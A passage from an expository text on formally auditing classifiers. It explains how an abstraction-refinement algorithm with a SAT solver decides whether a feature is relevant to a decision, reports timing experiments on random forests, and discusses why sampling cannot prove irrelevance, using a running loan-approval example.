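Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva give an algorithm for relevance that works with any classifier for which a program can check sufficiency. It uses abstraction refinement, a technique from the verification of hardware and software. The algorithm starts with all the sets that contain *t* as candidates and repeats these steps:

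1. A SAT solver picks a candidate. If none is left, *t* is irrelevant.
2. If the candidate is not sufficient, neither is any of its subsets. The algorithm adds the rule that future candidates must include at least one feature from outside it.
3. If the candidate is sufficient with *t* but not without it, *t* is relevant.
4. If the candidate is sufficient even without *t*, so is every larger set. The algorithm adds the rule that future candidates must leave out at least one of its features other than *t*.

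The algorithm could test Ana's income as follows:

| Candidate | Sufficient? | Sufficient without I? | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {I} | no | not tested | include G, H, P or C |
| {I, H, P, C} | no | not tested | include G |
| {I, G} | yes | yes | leave out G |

The last two rules contradict each other, so income is irrelevant to her approval. Three candidates were enough to rule out all 16 sets that contain income. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

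The largest experiments used random forests of 100 trees, trained on 18 public datasets with 7 to 40 features. For each dataset, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva ran up to 200 tests, each on a random instance and a random feature. The table gives average times for some of the datasets, with the average number of rounds in brackets:

| Dataset | Features | Nodes | Relevant | Time if relevant | Time if irrelevant |
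|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 7 | 1,426 | 97% | 0.1 s (4) | 0.1 s (20) |
| Vowel | 13 | 10,176 | 98% | 4.1 s (19) | 5.7 s (56) |
| Mushroom | 22 | 2,078 | 90% | 0.2 s (46) | 2.8 s (1,375) |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 1,566 | 98% | 6.4 s (1,272) | 0.6 s (232) |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 2,268 | 71% | 0.6 s (285) | 20.5 s (11,261) |
| Texture | 40 | 3,040 | 97% | 6.9 s (210) | 62.0 s (5,522) |

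Showing that a feature is irrelevant usually took longer than showing that it is relevant, because the algorithm has to rule out every candidate instead of finding one that works. Even so, no test ran out of time. Two general-purpose solvers for formulas with "for all" and "there is" did far worse, and on the texture data neither solved any query within 20 minutes.

In 16 of the 18 datasets, more than half the features tested were relevant. Some of the irrelevant features did not occur in the forest, so one could have identified them immediately by inspecting the model.

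Huang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar algorithm on monotone neural networks for five small datasets. The average time per test was between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds, and running the network took at least 97% of that time. They also tested circuits with 183 to 513 features, for which they could write the whole question as one formula for a SAT solver. The average times were below 25 seconds, though the slowest case took almost 16 minutes.

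These results show that auditing a moderate-sized model can be feasible even though the problem is hard in the worst case. They do not extend to large neural networks, where even one sufficiency check may be infeasible and proving a feature irrelevant could require thousands of checks.

### What tests on samples can prove

An auditor who can only run the model can still prove that a feature matters. If changing only that feature changes a decision, two runs are enough to show that the feature is necessary to that decision and useful to the model. Overdetermined cases take a few more runs. For Ben, running the model without his guarantor, without his high income, and without both proves that {G, I} is a contrastive explanation, so both features are relevant.

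The same kind of test cannot prove that a feature does not matter unless it covers every combination of values. If 10,000 random tests find no effect, the auditor can be 95% confident that the feature is decisive for fewer than about 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way, but those few inputs may be the important ones. If a feature matters only when 39 other yes/no features have one particular combination of values, a billion random tests have about a 0.2% chance of finding that combination.

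We can also conclude little about a single decision from confidence about most inputs. A feature could be relevant to Ana's approval through combinations of changes that no sample included. Explanations based on sampling have the same weakness. Fernandes and Rocha found that the explanations from Anchors were shorter than those from their exact method but were not faithful to the model.

Some shortcuts guarantee that a set of features is sufficient, but not that every feature in it is relevant. In a random forest, a set of features that determines the output of more than half the trees also determines the vote. Audemard and colleagues use this to find sufficient sets quickly. In their example, a forest decides that a flower is not a *Cattleya* orchid. The number of leaves occurs in two of the three explanations found this way but in none of the sufficient reasons.

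Another shortcut does prove irrelevance for many decisions. The shortcut is to find the necessary features by changing one feature at a time, then check whether they are sufficient together. Every sufficient reason contains all the necessary features, so if these are sufficient, they form the only sufficient reason and every other feature is irrelevant. For Ana, five runs show that only the guarantor is necessary. Because the loan rule is monotone, one more run, with all her other features set to 0, shows that the guarantor is also sufficient.

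This method works exactly when a decision has only one sufficient reason, as 24 of the 32 loan decisions do. In the other eight, including Ben's, the necessary features together are not sufficient, so the auditor has to search for the remaining reasons.
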